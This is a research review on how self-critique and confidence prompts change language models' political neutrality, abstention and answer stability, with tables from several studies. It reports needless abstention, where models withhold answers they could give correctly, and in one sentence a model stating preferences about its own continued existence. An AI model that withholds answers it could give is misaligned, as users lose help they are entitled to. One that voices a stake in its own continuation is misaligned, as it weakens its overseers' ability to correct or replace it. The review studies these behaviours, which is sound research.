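| Model | ProCon: answer | ProCon: judge | ProCon: debate | Moral: answer | Moral: judge | Moral: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1 | 11 | 40 | 3 | 1 |
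| GPT-4o | 94 | 18 | 28 | 84 | 39 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 0 | 17 | 47 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 0 | 64 | 74 | 3 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13 | 38 | 79 | 14 | 19 |

All five models were far less neutral as judges than as answerers. But they may have been picking the better argument rather than taking a side on the issue, because the researchers told them to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. When the researchers replaced the texts with one-word answers, GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores and became extremely neutral. However, changing which models debated made little difference to how often a given judge declared a tie, so the quality of the arguments can't fully explain the judges' lower neutrality.

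The answerers' high neutrality also depended on the prompt. Without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side. And the judges never compared a neutral answer with a partisan one, as a model must when it critiques its own neutral answer.

### A study in which reflection favoured neutrality

In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o-mini classified its own texts as partisan or non-partisan but didn't rewrite them. The paper reports a 100% reduction in partisan responses while keeping 87.7% of the non-partisan ones. These figures measure how well the model classified the texts, although they appear to show that self-reflection makes models more neutral rather than more likely to take sides. Reflection did little for accuracy on exam questions.

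The researchers had three small models write about US policy on topics such as healthcare and gun control. One prompt asked for the model's perspective, and another also told it to consider Democratic and Republican viewpoints. Two larger models labelled the results, and the researchers kept 600 texts on which both agreed, half partisan and half moderate. They then asked each small model to label its earlier texts as partisan or moderate. The reported reduction assumes a system would block or replace every text the model labels partisan.

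This design can't show whether reflection turns a neutral answer into an opinion, because the model can't revise anything. It resembles the filters described earlier that can withdraw an answer but never add one. The IBM survey let models move in either direction and found only small changes after reflection, mostly towards neutrality. The two results are compatible, since a model may be good at recognising partisan text when asked to look for it but seldom change its own answer when merely told to reconsider.

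The classification result also depends heavily on wording. GPT-4o-mini identified all the partisan texts when Liu and colleagues asked whether its response was Democratic-aligned, Republican-aligned or moderate, but only 1% when they asked just whether the response was moderate. With the first wording, Gemini 1.5 Flash identified 44% of the partisan texts. Llama 3.2 3B identified 74% but also labelled three-quarters of the moderate texts as partisan, so its overall accuracy was no better than guessing.

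### Newer models

The IBM survey tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and no one appears to have repeated it with 2026 models. The closest newer evidence is *PoliticsBench* (2026), which puts models through political role-play and splits each stage into a thinking part and a response. Some models moved past an initially neutral answer in the thinking part, though most argued both sides and settled on a compromise. Their later reflections rarely concluded that they should have been more ideological, and more often listed better communication, more empathy or stronger evidence as improvements. As in the IBM survey, opinions emerged more during reasoning than during later reflection.

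In a related, non-political case, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 became more willing to state preferences about its own continued existence when allowed to reason at greater length.

Other recent studies vary the prompt but don't isolate self-critique. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models gave their positions on 24 issues under several kinds of prompt. The position stayed the same in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, and an opposing argument changed it in 45. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which asks models to support or oppose politicians' social media posts, found that few neutral answers stayed neutral across prompting methods. So a neutral answer to one prompt is weak evidence that the model will stay neutral under another.

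Refusal is still common on some topics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Claude refused 92% of the time on abortion, Gemma (Google's open model) refused every time, and GPT refused only 7% of the time. On climate change, Gemma refused 16% of the time and the other five systems almost never did. Counting refusals as the midpoint of the scale, as IBM's index does, shrank one of the audit's estimated effects for DeepSeek on abortion from 1.53 to 0.36. A repeat of the IBM survey would therefore need to report refusals separately.

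### Candour or a product of the prompt?

When a model first refuses and then gives an opinion, it may be disclosing a leaning it had all along. Kour and colleagues found some support for this. When they asked models directly which side of each debate they aligned with, the models described themselves as more neutral than their answers to the detailed questions suggested. A user who asks such a model for advice might be better off knowing which way it leans.

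*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models can have hidden leanings. It tested six models on 220 contested questions. On public policy, two of the six declined to reach a verdict, three adopted and amplified the user's position, and one overrode it. One model's advice followed the user's politics almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activity identified the model's own side 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. Shifting that activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the three open models. This shows that a model's advice can conceal its own position, but this model went along with the user, and the same may not hold for one that refuses to give a verdict.

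The other interpretation is that the new prompt produced the opinion. The effects of a single added argument and the reversals in the IBM survey fit this view. Pradhan and colleagues also found that all six models could argue either side at full strength with no measurable trace of their own position, which fits it too. A fluent justification after a critique is therefore weak evidence that the model held the opinion before.

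But a refusal can also come from the prompt. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which tell it to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on political topics still under debate and suggest giving a fair overview of existing positions instead. If a model states an opinion after a critique prompt despite such instructions, the change may show only that it gave the prompt more weight than the instructions.

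If an opinion reflects a settled leaning, it should stay the same when the question is reworded, the options are reordered or the test is repeated. In Triedman and Shmatikov's tests, which used six wordings that varied the order of the options, models chose the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. Stability alone wouldn't prove that a model was withholding the opinion when it refused, since a new prompt could produce the same opinion every time. But instability would be strong evidence against the candour view, and in the IBM survey most models became less consistent from run to run after reflection.

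Opinions are also more useful on some questions than on others. Radharapu and colleagues note that neutrality isn't always the right response to disagreement. For example, laws on alcohol differ between countries, and a developer may want a model to give the local rule instead of calling the matter debatable.

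## Does asking for confidence make models answer more or less often?

Asking a model for its confidence can make it answer more or less often, and the effect may depend partly on the order of the steps. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini answered more than twice as large a share of questions when the prompt asked for an answer followed by a confidence score. In another, six models rated their confidence before choosing whether to answer, and five of them abstained more often, though usually by only a few percentage points.

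A user who wants to know a computer scientist's birthday can ask for the model's confidence in several ways. They can ask the model to attach a rating to its answer, as in "14 March, 40% confident". They can ask for the rating first and then let the model answer or decline. They can also add a rule, such as "answer only if you are more than 70% confident", which either the model or a separate program applies. If they ask for a rating in a later message, the model has already answered or abstained, so the rating can affect whether it answers only if it gets another turn.

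### Ratings attached to the answer

The GPT-5 mini result comes from I-CALM, the prompt by Zong and colleagues that combines a confidence request with payoffs and principles. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The model writes its answer and then a confidence score between 0 and 1, or leaves the score blank if it declines to answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that leans towards obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with the full prompt and 25% with only the payoffs and principles.

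The request therefore raised coverage by 31 percentage points. The error rates in the two runs imply that about 18 of those points were right answers and 13 were wrong ones. Under the announced payoffs, the extra answers lowered the score. Abstaining earned 0.4 points, so an answer was worth giving only if it was more than 70% likely to be right. With the confidence request, 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right and its average score works out at 0.34 points per question. Without the request, 74% were right and the score was 0.42. Always abstaining would have scored 0.40. If abstaining had earned nothing, the request would have raised the score from 0.12 to 0.16.

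Zong and colleagues see the confidence request as a safeguard against excessive abstention, because it made abstentions better targeted. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, a gap of about 44 points. Without that request, the gap was 30 points.

The researchers also ran a plainer prompt that simply permits the model to say "I don't know". The table compares it with I-CALM on PopQA and SimpleQA-Verified, a checked version of the SimpleQA test. Wrong answers are shown as a share of all questions.

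| Test and model | Answered: plain | Answered: I-CALM | Wrong: plain | Wrong: I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, GPT-5 mini | 29% | 56% | 6% | 20% |
| PopQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 71% | 23% | 23% |
| PopQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 45% | 0% | 23% |
| SimpleQA-Verified, GPT-5 mini | 16% | 74% | 13% | 64% |
| SimpleQA-Verified, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62% | 83% | 42% | 58% |
| SimpleQA-Verified, Llama 3 8B | 0% | 48% | 0% | 43% |

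I-CALM led to more answers in five of the six comparisons and about the same number in the other. The confidence request is the most likely cause, since the rest of the prompt seems to discourage answering. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of PopQA questions with the full prompt, 76% without the payoffs, and 68% without the principles. The researchers tested these removals in detail only on that model, so the other comparisons are weaker evidence about the confidence request.

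One plausible explanation is that a score gives the model another way to express doubt. A model that is 30% sure can give its answer and write 0.3 beside it, instead of having to either assert the answer or decline. This resembles the hedged replies that some graders count as abstentions and others as commitments. Zong and colleagues counted every such reply as an answer. A user who reads the score may not be misled, but a program that saves only the answer would lose the warning.

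### Ratings before the choice

*Beyond Confidence* tested six models on hard questions from nine tasks, including factual recall, expert-level maths and science, and moral judgement. One prompt said only that answering and abstaining were both valid. Another told the model to reflect on how confident it was that it could solve the task, rate that confidence from 1 to 10, and then answer or abstain. In a separate run, the models had to answer every question, which showed which ones each model would have got wrong.

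The researchers measured the quality of the abstentions with *F1*, which combines two shares. *Precision* is the share of a model's abstentions that fall on questions it gets wrong when it has to answer. *Recall* is the share of all those questions on which it abstains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong when it has to answer. If it abstains on 20 questions, including 16 it would have got wrong, its precision is 80%, its recall is 27% and its F1 is 0.40. If it abstains on 40, including 32 it would have got wrong, its precision is still 80% but its F1 rises to 0.64. F1 can therefore rise because a model abstains more often, even if it is no better at choosing which questions to abstain on.

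Other versions of the prompt replaced confidence with effort ("how much effort will you need to expend to solve the task correctly?") or with the model's opinion of its own ability. The table gives F1 for each. The paper reports abstention rates only by task, so the last two columns are estimates across all questions, calculated from F1 and the models' accuracy.

| Model | F1: free choice | F1: confidence | F1: effort | F1: ability | Abstained: free choice | Abstained: confidence |
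|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.387 | 0.419 | 0.425 | 0.416 | 16% | 17% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.323 | 0.487 | 0.594 | 0.560 | 15% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.424 | 0.468 | 0.546 | 0.482 | 20% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.186 | 0.185 | 7% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.126 | 0.176 | 0.060 | 0.154 | 6% | 8% |

Only Claude changed much after rating its confidence, and its F1 rose because it abstained more often. Its abstention precision fell from about 95% with a free choice to about 92%, while its recall rose from about 19% to 33%. This was an improvement overall, because Claude's wrong answers fell from about 58% of all questions to 48%, while its right answers fell only from about 27% to 26%.

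Much of Claude's change came from the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level problems. When it was free to abstain, it did so on only 0.6% of them, although it got just 4% right when it had to answer. Its abstention rate rose to 36% after a confidence rating, 53% after an ability rating and 67% after an effort rating. On factual recall, where it already abstained 55% of the time, a confidence rating raised the rate by only 2 percentage points. The rating seems to have helped most where Claude had been attempting problems it could rarely solve.

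Abstention rose in some cases after a rating and fell in others. Llama abstained more on factual recall (from 8% to 29%) but less on multilingual reasoning (from 16% to 3%) and on the moral questions (from 26% to 2%). DeepSeek's abstention on the moral questions fell from 51% to 35% after a confidence rating, and to 16% after an effort or ability rating. Claude's rose on the same questions, from 12% to 44% after a confidence rating and to 81% after an ability rating. The moral results deserve little weight because the rates are consistent with a set of only 43 questions, and Claude's forced answers matched the answer key on just one of them, which casts doubt on the key or the scoring.

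Effort ratings gave the highest F1 for every model except Llama. After rating its effort, Llama abstained on only about 3% of all questions, half its rate with a free choice, whereas the same prompt made Claude much more cautious. Gemini almost never abstained under any prompt, even though it could have used its own ratings to avoid errors. When the researchers ranked the questions by Gemini's confidence rating and averaged its accuracy over every possible cutoff, the result was 66%, compared with about 52% for a random order.

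These prompts ask the model to reflect as well as to rate, so either part could have caused the change. Asking for an unrelated rating before the choice would help separate the two effects. The researchers asked elsewhere how pleasant each task was, which could have served as the unrelated rating, but they didn't include that question in the abstention test.

The order of the steps might explain why asking for confidence increased abstention here but reduced it in the I-CALM experiment. A model that first writes a low rating has a reason to decline, while one that writes its score after the answer can express doubt and still answer. But the two experiments also used different models, questions and wording, and nobody seems to have varied only the order.

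### A program that applies the cutoff

Gemini's failure to act on its ratings suggests taking the decision away from the model. Şenol does this with Chain-of-Self-Questioning, the threshold method that raised answered accuracy on TruthfulQA at the cost of coverage. Suppose the question is whether the Rhine or the Elbe is longer. The method has these steps:

1. The model lists the information it needs, here the length of each river, without answering the question.
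2. For each item, a new prompt asks the model to state the fact it would rely on and to rate its confidence in that fact from 0 to 100.
3. A program averages the ratings. If the model gives 95 for the Rhine and 80 for the Elbe, the average is 87.5, which falls short of a threshold of 90, and the program prints "I don't know" without consulting the model again.
4. If the average reaches the threshold, the model sees its accepted facts and answers. On multiple-choice questions it may still abstain at this point.

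Most ratings are near the top of the scale, so most thresholds have similar effects. Across eleven models on TruthfulQA, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%. Only the last increase, to 0.90, had a larger effect, lowering coverage to 87.6% and wrong commitments to 8.9%. An average can also stay high when one essential fact is weak and the others are easy, so Şenol tried counting only the facts the model labels as critical. The results were similar, with 88.6% coverage and 9.2% wrong commitments.

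The method did better on 300 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, which five models answered in their own words. Wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4%, while right answers fell only from 58.8% to about 55.6%. If abstaining scores zero, using the threshold improves the total score on these questions once the penalty for an error exceeds about a quarter of the credit for a right answer. On TruthfulQA, the penalty must be about twice the credit.

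The comparison's basic weakness is that the baseline models had to answer every question. Any method that allows abstention will tend to make fewer wrong commitments than one that forbids it. Abstaining at random on the same share of TruthfulQA questions would have cut the rate of wrong commitments only from 13.1% to about 11.5%, so the method did choose better than chance. But the models might have done as well if the reasoning prompt had simply let them say "I don't know". Şenol confirms in the appendix that the experiment had no such condition, so it can't show whether rating each fact makes a model that can already abstain do so more often or choose better when to abstain. In the *Beyond Confidence* experiment, where the baseline did allow abstention, asking for a confidence rating made little difference to most models.

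Şenol's scores are also surprisingly uniform for models that differ so much in ability. Eight of the eleven models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, got between 89.0% and 89.2% of the TruthfulQA questions right when they answered directly. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B slightly outscored GPT-5.5. Faulty answer keys may have capped the scores, or the evaluation may contain an error. In either case, agreement among all eleven models adds less support than it seems to.

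Zong and colleagues offer a better comparison of a program's cutoff with a model's own decision. They took answers from a prompt that asked for confidence without mentioning payoffs or principles, and kept the most confident ones, matching the number that I-CALM had produced. For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, 32.3% of the answers that passed the cutoff were wrong, compared with 35.5% of those the model gave under I-CALM. For Gemini, the two methods had nearly equal error rates. For Llama, the cutoff did worse, with 57.1% wrong compared with 51.5%. Applying a cutoff therefore doesn't always give more accurate answers than letting the model decide, but it lets a developer set the coverage exactly.

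### Telling the model where to draw the line

A prompt can also state the points for each outcome and let the model decide whether to answer. If a right answer earns *R* points, a wrong one loses *L* and an abstention earns *A*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (*L* + *A*)/(*R* + *L*). To test whether GPT-5 mini adjusts to these values, Zong and colleagues made one of them a hundred times larger. In these runs the prompt asked for confidence but left out the principles.

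| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Chance of being right needed | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 68% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | answering never pays | 43% |

The 75% and 43% are estimates from the reported error rates. The larger penalty barely changed how often GPT-5 mini answered, and more than 40% of its answers were wrong. A model following the rule would have answered only when nearly certain. A reward of 40 points for "I don't know" did change its behaviour, but far too little given that a right answer earned only 1 point. GPT-5 mini appears to have responded to how attractive the prompt made abstention sound, without calculating when an answer was worth the risk.

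If the prompt states the cutoff, the model doesn't have to calculate it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. The prompt told the model to judge, without writing anything down, how likely its answer was to be right on a scale from 0 to 100. The model was to give its answer if that number was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose a fifth option, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers varied the threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

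GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the answers it still gave became more accurate. But it was far more cautious than its instructions required. The researchers compared its choices with its token-probability confidence, which they had measured and calibrated in an earlier run with no option to abstain. They then estimated the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving aside a correction for the difficulty of the question, it was roughly

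threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6.

By this formula, when the prompt told GPT-4o to answer if it was more than about 46% confident, it still abstained half the time on questions where its measured confidence was 80%. The formula also implies that a small difference in confidence affected GPT-4o's decision more than an equal difference in the threshold. The two had almost equal effects for DeepSeek, while confidence had less effect than the threshold for Gemma 3 27B.

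The gap may come partly from the measurement. The researchers told GPT-4o not to write down its rating and limited its replies to three tokens, so nobody knows what rating it would have given, or whether it formed one at all. Other parts of the study do indicate that confidence signals inside a model influence abstention. The fifth option may also have encouraged caution, since it offered expert help, unlike an ordinary "I don't know."

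How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the wording of the rule. Under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34% of the time above that. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%. For the main experiment, they used the one that produced 100% abstention. Gemma could therefore follow the rule under favourable wording, but because the researchers chose the wording for its success, the main experiment doesn't show how Gemma would respond to a typical user's version.

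Prompt wording can make a model abstain often even without a confidence request. In another part of the study, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and advised the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question had a correct option, but GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. The rates for the four main models ranged from 27% to 82%. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4%, so Kumaran and colleagues dropped it from the analysis. A confidence request therefore has to be compared with a prompt that offers abstention in the same words. Otherwise, the effect of that wording may be mistaken for an effect of asking for confidence.

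### Does a confidence rating make an answer firmer?

A model that has committed to an answer may still abandon it when a user objects. Research on people suggests that repeatedly expressing an attitude makes it harder to change (Petrocelli et al., 2007). In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested whether asking language models for confidence has a similar effect. They found that it more often made the models' answers easier to overturn.

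The experiment tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, using only questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident. Over four turns, each model read messages written by GPT-4o to argue for the wrong answer. The messages repeated the claim or appealed to logic, credibility or emotion, and some versions added tactics such as invented statistics or a claim of authority. After each turn, the model responded to a separate prompt with only yes or no. In the confidence condition, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer.

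The main score, robustness, is 100% minus the share of questions on which a model started with the right answer and switched to the wrong one. When the prompt asked for confidence, average robustness across the persuasion tactics fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by an average of 18.7 points. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 61.1% to 4.9% on the hate-speech questions, even without the added tactics. Qwen 2.5 72B became easier to persuade in every condition.

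The two models that had been easiest to persuade often improved instead. Without the added tactics, Mistral 7B rose from 8.9% to 45.2% on general knowledge and from 4.7% to 28.1% on medicine. Llama 3.2 3B improved most on hate speech, from 4.7% to 19.1%. If confidence requests were equally likely to help or harm in each combination, at least 12 of 18 would show harm about 12% of the time. The evidence for a general rule is weak, but the losses in some models are large and consistent enough to take seriously.

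The score could also overstate robustness in the confidence condition. It counts initial mistakes as robustness, because a model that starts with the wrong answer can't switch away from the right one. After the researchers trained the models to resist persuasion later in the study, Mistral 7B gave the right initial answer 91.9% of the time without a confidence request and 79.1% with one. If the original Mistral also made more initial errors when asked for confidence, part of its apparent gain in robustness came from those errors.

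Huang and colleagues suggest that stating confidence may bring out doubts that would otherwise stay hidden, or that producing a score may make it harder for a model to keep its answer. They also suggest that the score may be only loosely related to whatever keeps an answer stable. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. Ratings did tend to fall from an initial average of 4.2 out of 5 before a model switched answers, so users could treat a falling rating as a warning that the model is about to switch.

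None of these models could abstain, so the experiment measures how firmly models keep to an answer and doesn't directly measure whether they would choose to give one. Still, it points to a risk in using confidence ratings to encourage careful answers. A model that answers correctly and rates its confidence highly might then be easier to talk out of that answer than if the user hadn't asked for a rating.

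## How often are withheld answers right?

On some multiple-choice tests, about half or more of the answers that models withhold are right, but most are wrong on very hard questions and on many questions where the model has to write its own answer. This limits how much self-critique can help, because a critique prompt adds no information about the question. Unless it also leads the model to a better answer, it can only recover correct answers that the model had withheld.

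### A formula for withheld answers

Suppose a model answers every question and then chooses which answers to withhold. Let *a* be the share of all its answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers it withholds and *w* the share of wrong answers it withholds. Withheld right answers make up *a* × *r* of all questions and withheld wrong ones (1 − *a*) × *w*, so

accuracy of withheld answers = *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*).

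Half of the answers a model withholds can be right even if it is more likely to withhold a wrong answer than a right one. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and withholds 35% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, it withholds 21 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 51% of the withheld answers are right. Of the 59 answers it commits to, 39 are right, or 66%.

Dividing the right withheld answers by the wrong ones gives the odds:

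odds = *a*/(1 − *a*) × *r*/*w*

In the example, the odds are 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. Releasing all the withheld answers therefore raises the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.05 and lowers it if the penalty is higher. A critique that released only the right answers would do better, but it could add at most *ar* to overall accuracy, here 21 percentage points.

### Answers given first and withheld later

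*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides all three numbers. Each model first answered every question without knowing that it could later abstain. In a separate prompt, it then saw the question and its answer, and chose whether to give the user that answer or abstain. This prompt included the "better to be safe than sorry" warning that had made GPT-4o abstain so often in the earlier experiment.

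The table covers four models that answered without reasoning first. The SimpleQA questions had four options, and the MMLU-Pro questions, which were on science and maths, had ten. The last three columns are calculated from Kumaran's rates.

| Test and model | All answers: right | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Withheld: right | Committed: right | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
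| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 62% | 75% | 49% | 64% | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | 58% | 14% | 17% | 53% | 59% | 1.14 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 64% | 65% | 85% | 57% | 80% | 1.35 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 7% | 13% | 49% | 66% | 0.96 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | 29% | 78% | 85% | 27% | 38% | 0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | 49% | 2% | 10% | 19% | 52% | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 32% | 61% | 79% | 26% | 46% | 0.36 |
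| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 235B | 43% | 18% | 41% | 25% | 51% | 0.34 |

Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but the gap was only 3 to 22 percentage points. On SimpleQA, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, releasing all the withheld answers would raise the score modestly for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 and lower it slightly for the other two. On MMLU-Pro, it would lower the score unless the penalty were small.

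The possible gain also depends on how much a model withholds. GPT-4o withheld 1,444 of its 2,000 SimpleQA answers. About 830 of the withheld answers were right and 614 were wrong. Qwen withheld so few that even a perfect critique could have added only about 4 points to its overall accuracy. Current models differ at least as much. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test of Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions that had a right option. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on about 1% of all questions, so it had almost no abstentions to convert into answers.

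Kumaran repeated the experiment without the warning. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, and 52% of the answers it still withheld were right. Of the additional answers it had withheld because of the warning, about 62% were right, almost the same as its accuracy on all the questions. The warning therefore suppressed right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, and a critique that only cancelled its effect would release answers of about average accuracy. Gemma 3 was even less selective on MMLU-Pro, where it withheld 74.7% of its right answers and 75.1% of its wrong ones without the warning.

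Four reasoning models did the same task, with the warning, on these tests and two harder ones. SuperGPQA-hard has graduate-level questions with up to ten options, and on Humanity's Last Exam the models wrote their own answers. Each cell gives the share of withheld answers that were right, then the share of committed answers that were right.

| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA-hard | Humanity's Last Exam |
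|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% / 93% | 70% / 95% | 43% / 71% | 13% / 36% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 71% / 82% | 50% / 89% | 40% / 61% | 2% / 11% |
| Kimi K2 | 68% / 75% | 50% / 84% | 40% / 68% | 12% / 22% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 51% / 67% | 41% / 89% | 33% / 62% | 6% / 8% |

Most of the SimpleQA answers Gemini withheld were right. It was nearly four times as likely to withhold a wrong answer as a right one, but 91% of its answers were right before it withheld any. Releasing the withheld answers would raise the score at a penalty of 1 or 2, but not at 3, where an answer must be more than 75% likely to be right. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen withheld about 123 answers, and only about 3 were right. Releasing any model's withheld answers on that test would lower the score even at a penalty of 0.15. The MMLU-Pro figures are rough because each model withheld only about 18 to 34 answers.

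### Abstentions caused by an extra option

The true-or-false experiment by Ling and colleagues is the clearest case of models withholding answers they could have given. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option, accuracy on the previously declined questions was about 66%, which corresponds to a break-even penalty of 1.95. Random guessing would break even at a penalty of 1.

Ling and colleagues correct for guessing by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so 66% accuracy implies that *k* is about 32%. On this assumption, the model knew the answer in roughly a third of the cases where it abstained. The assumption is crude, since a model may lean towards an answer without knowing it, but the correction helps avoid counting lucky guesses as hidden knowledge.

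Accuracy on the repeated questions varied widely around the average, from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and test. GPT-5.4-nano had the lowest accuracy, on a set of formal logic puzzles where it had abstained on 69.4% of the questions. Its accuracy there was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So although it had the most abstentions to convert into answers, it had almost nothing to gain from converting them unless the scoring penalized wrong answers no more than abstentions.

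The "Unknown" option produced many needless abstentions, but the models still used it more when they were likely to be wrong. When they had to choose true or false, they got 79% of all the questions right, compared with 66% of those they had declined to answer. When "Unknown" was available, about 91% of the answers they gave were right. These totals imply that the models withheld roughly 29% of the answers they would have got right and 57% of those they would have got wrong. They also chose "Unknown" for 85% of a separate set of questions where it was the right answer.

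The effect nearly disappeared on ordinary four-option exams, where models given an "Unknown" option abstained on only 0.2% to 7.4% of questions. When the researchers repeated the affected true-or-false questions three times with "Unknown" still available, the models abstained all three times on 66% of them. Repeating a question may therefore turn few of these abstentions into answers, and a critique prompt that still offers "Unknown" could have the same problem.

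It's less clear whether the models had reached the right answers before they abstained. According to a separate classifier, 40.6% of their reasoning traces pointed to the right answer and 37.4% to the wrong one, a split the researchers acknowledge is no different from chance. Their better evidence is the models' accuracy after the option to abstain was removed.

### "Lost value" in Chain-of-Self-Questioning

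Şenol compares each abstention with the same model's answer from a separate run, in which it was prompted to reason and then choose an option. An abstention is "correct" if that answer was wrong and "lost value" if it was right. With the main version of Chain-of-Self-Questioning at a threshold of 0.9, the eleven models abstained on an average of 100.5 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions. On average, 31.3% of these abstentions were correct and 68.7% were lost value.

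The method's share of correct abstentions was more than double what abstaining at random would have produced. The models got 86.9% of all the questions right, so random abstention would have produced only about 13% correct abstentions and 87% lost value. Most of the answers the method withheld were still right because the models gave so few wrong ones.

The break-even penalty for releasing these answers is 68.7/31.3, or about 2.2, close to the penalty of about 2 implied by the method's overall scores. It was somewhat lower for two other versions of the method. In the version that counted only the facts the model labelled critical, 64.0% of the withheld answers were right. In the version that combined several confidence checks, 65.6% were right.

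On Natural Questions, where the models wrote their own answers, the same method withheld answers that were much less likely to be right. Şenol doesn't classify those abstentions, but the totals given earlier imply that about 19% of the withheld answers were right, if the method changed few of the answers it let through. The difference between the two results is large, but the uniform scores noted earlier are a reason for caution about both.

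### Questions without a list of options

Withheld answers were also rarely right in other experiments with open questions. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) tested models that search documents before answering and had learned to reply "unknown" if the documents did not contain the answer. When the researchers forced Qwen3-8B to answer the questions it had declined, its answers exactly matched the reference only 10.9% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the questions it had chosen to answer. Including the forced answers would lower the score at any penalty above about 0.12 per wrong answer.

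Earlier sections gave similar results. By the formula, about 19% of the answers that GPT-5 mini withheld on PopQA in the I-CALM experiment were right. When abstaining earned nothing in the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 mini answered more questions, and about one in eleven of the added answers was right. Kumaran's models did far better on SimpleQA questions, but they chose from four options. Random guessing gets a quarter of such questions right on average, and partial knowledge can help a model eliminate options. A user who asks for a birthday provides no options, so the results for open questions are a better guide to how often a converted answer would be right.

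A model that abstains without being invited to may also be especially unlikely to have a good answer. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used models' internal activity, recorded after they read a question but before they answered, to predict whether the answer would be right. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to answer in a specific format. They did so mostly on questions where the internal signal was least favourable, even compared with questions they tried to answer and got wrong. One would expect the opposite pattern if "I don't know" were only a habit triggered by the prompt.

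Models invited to abstain can still be somewhat more likely to withhold wrong answers than right ones. In *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, a small personal project, nine open models answered 247 obscure questions based on random Wikipedia pages. Permission to leave answers blank led them to withdraw 17.4% of their wrong answers and 9.5% of their right ones. The odds that a withdrawn answer was right were therefore 0.55 times the odds for the models' answers overall. At that ratio, 35% of the withdrawn answers would be right for a model that got half the questions right, and 12% for one that got a fifth right. The benefit of reversing the same cautious instruction therefore depends heavily on how much the model knew.

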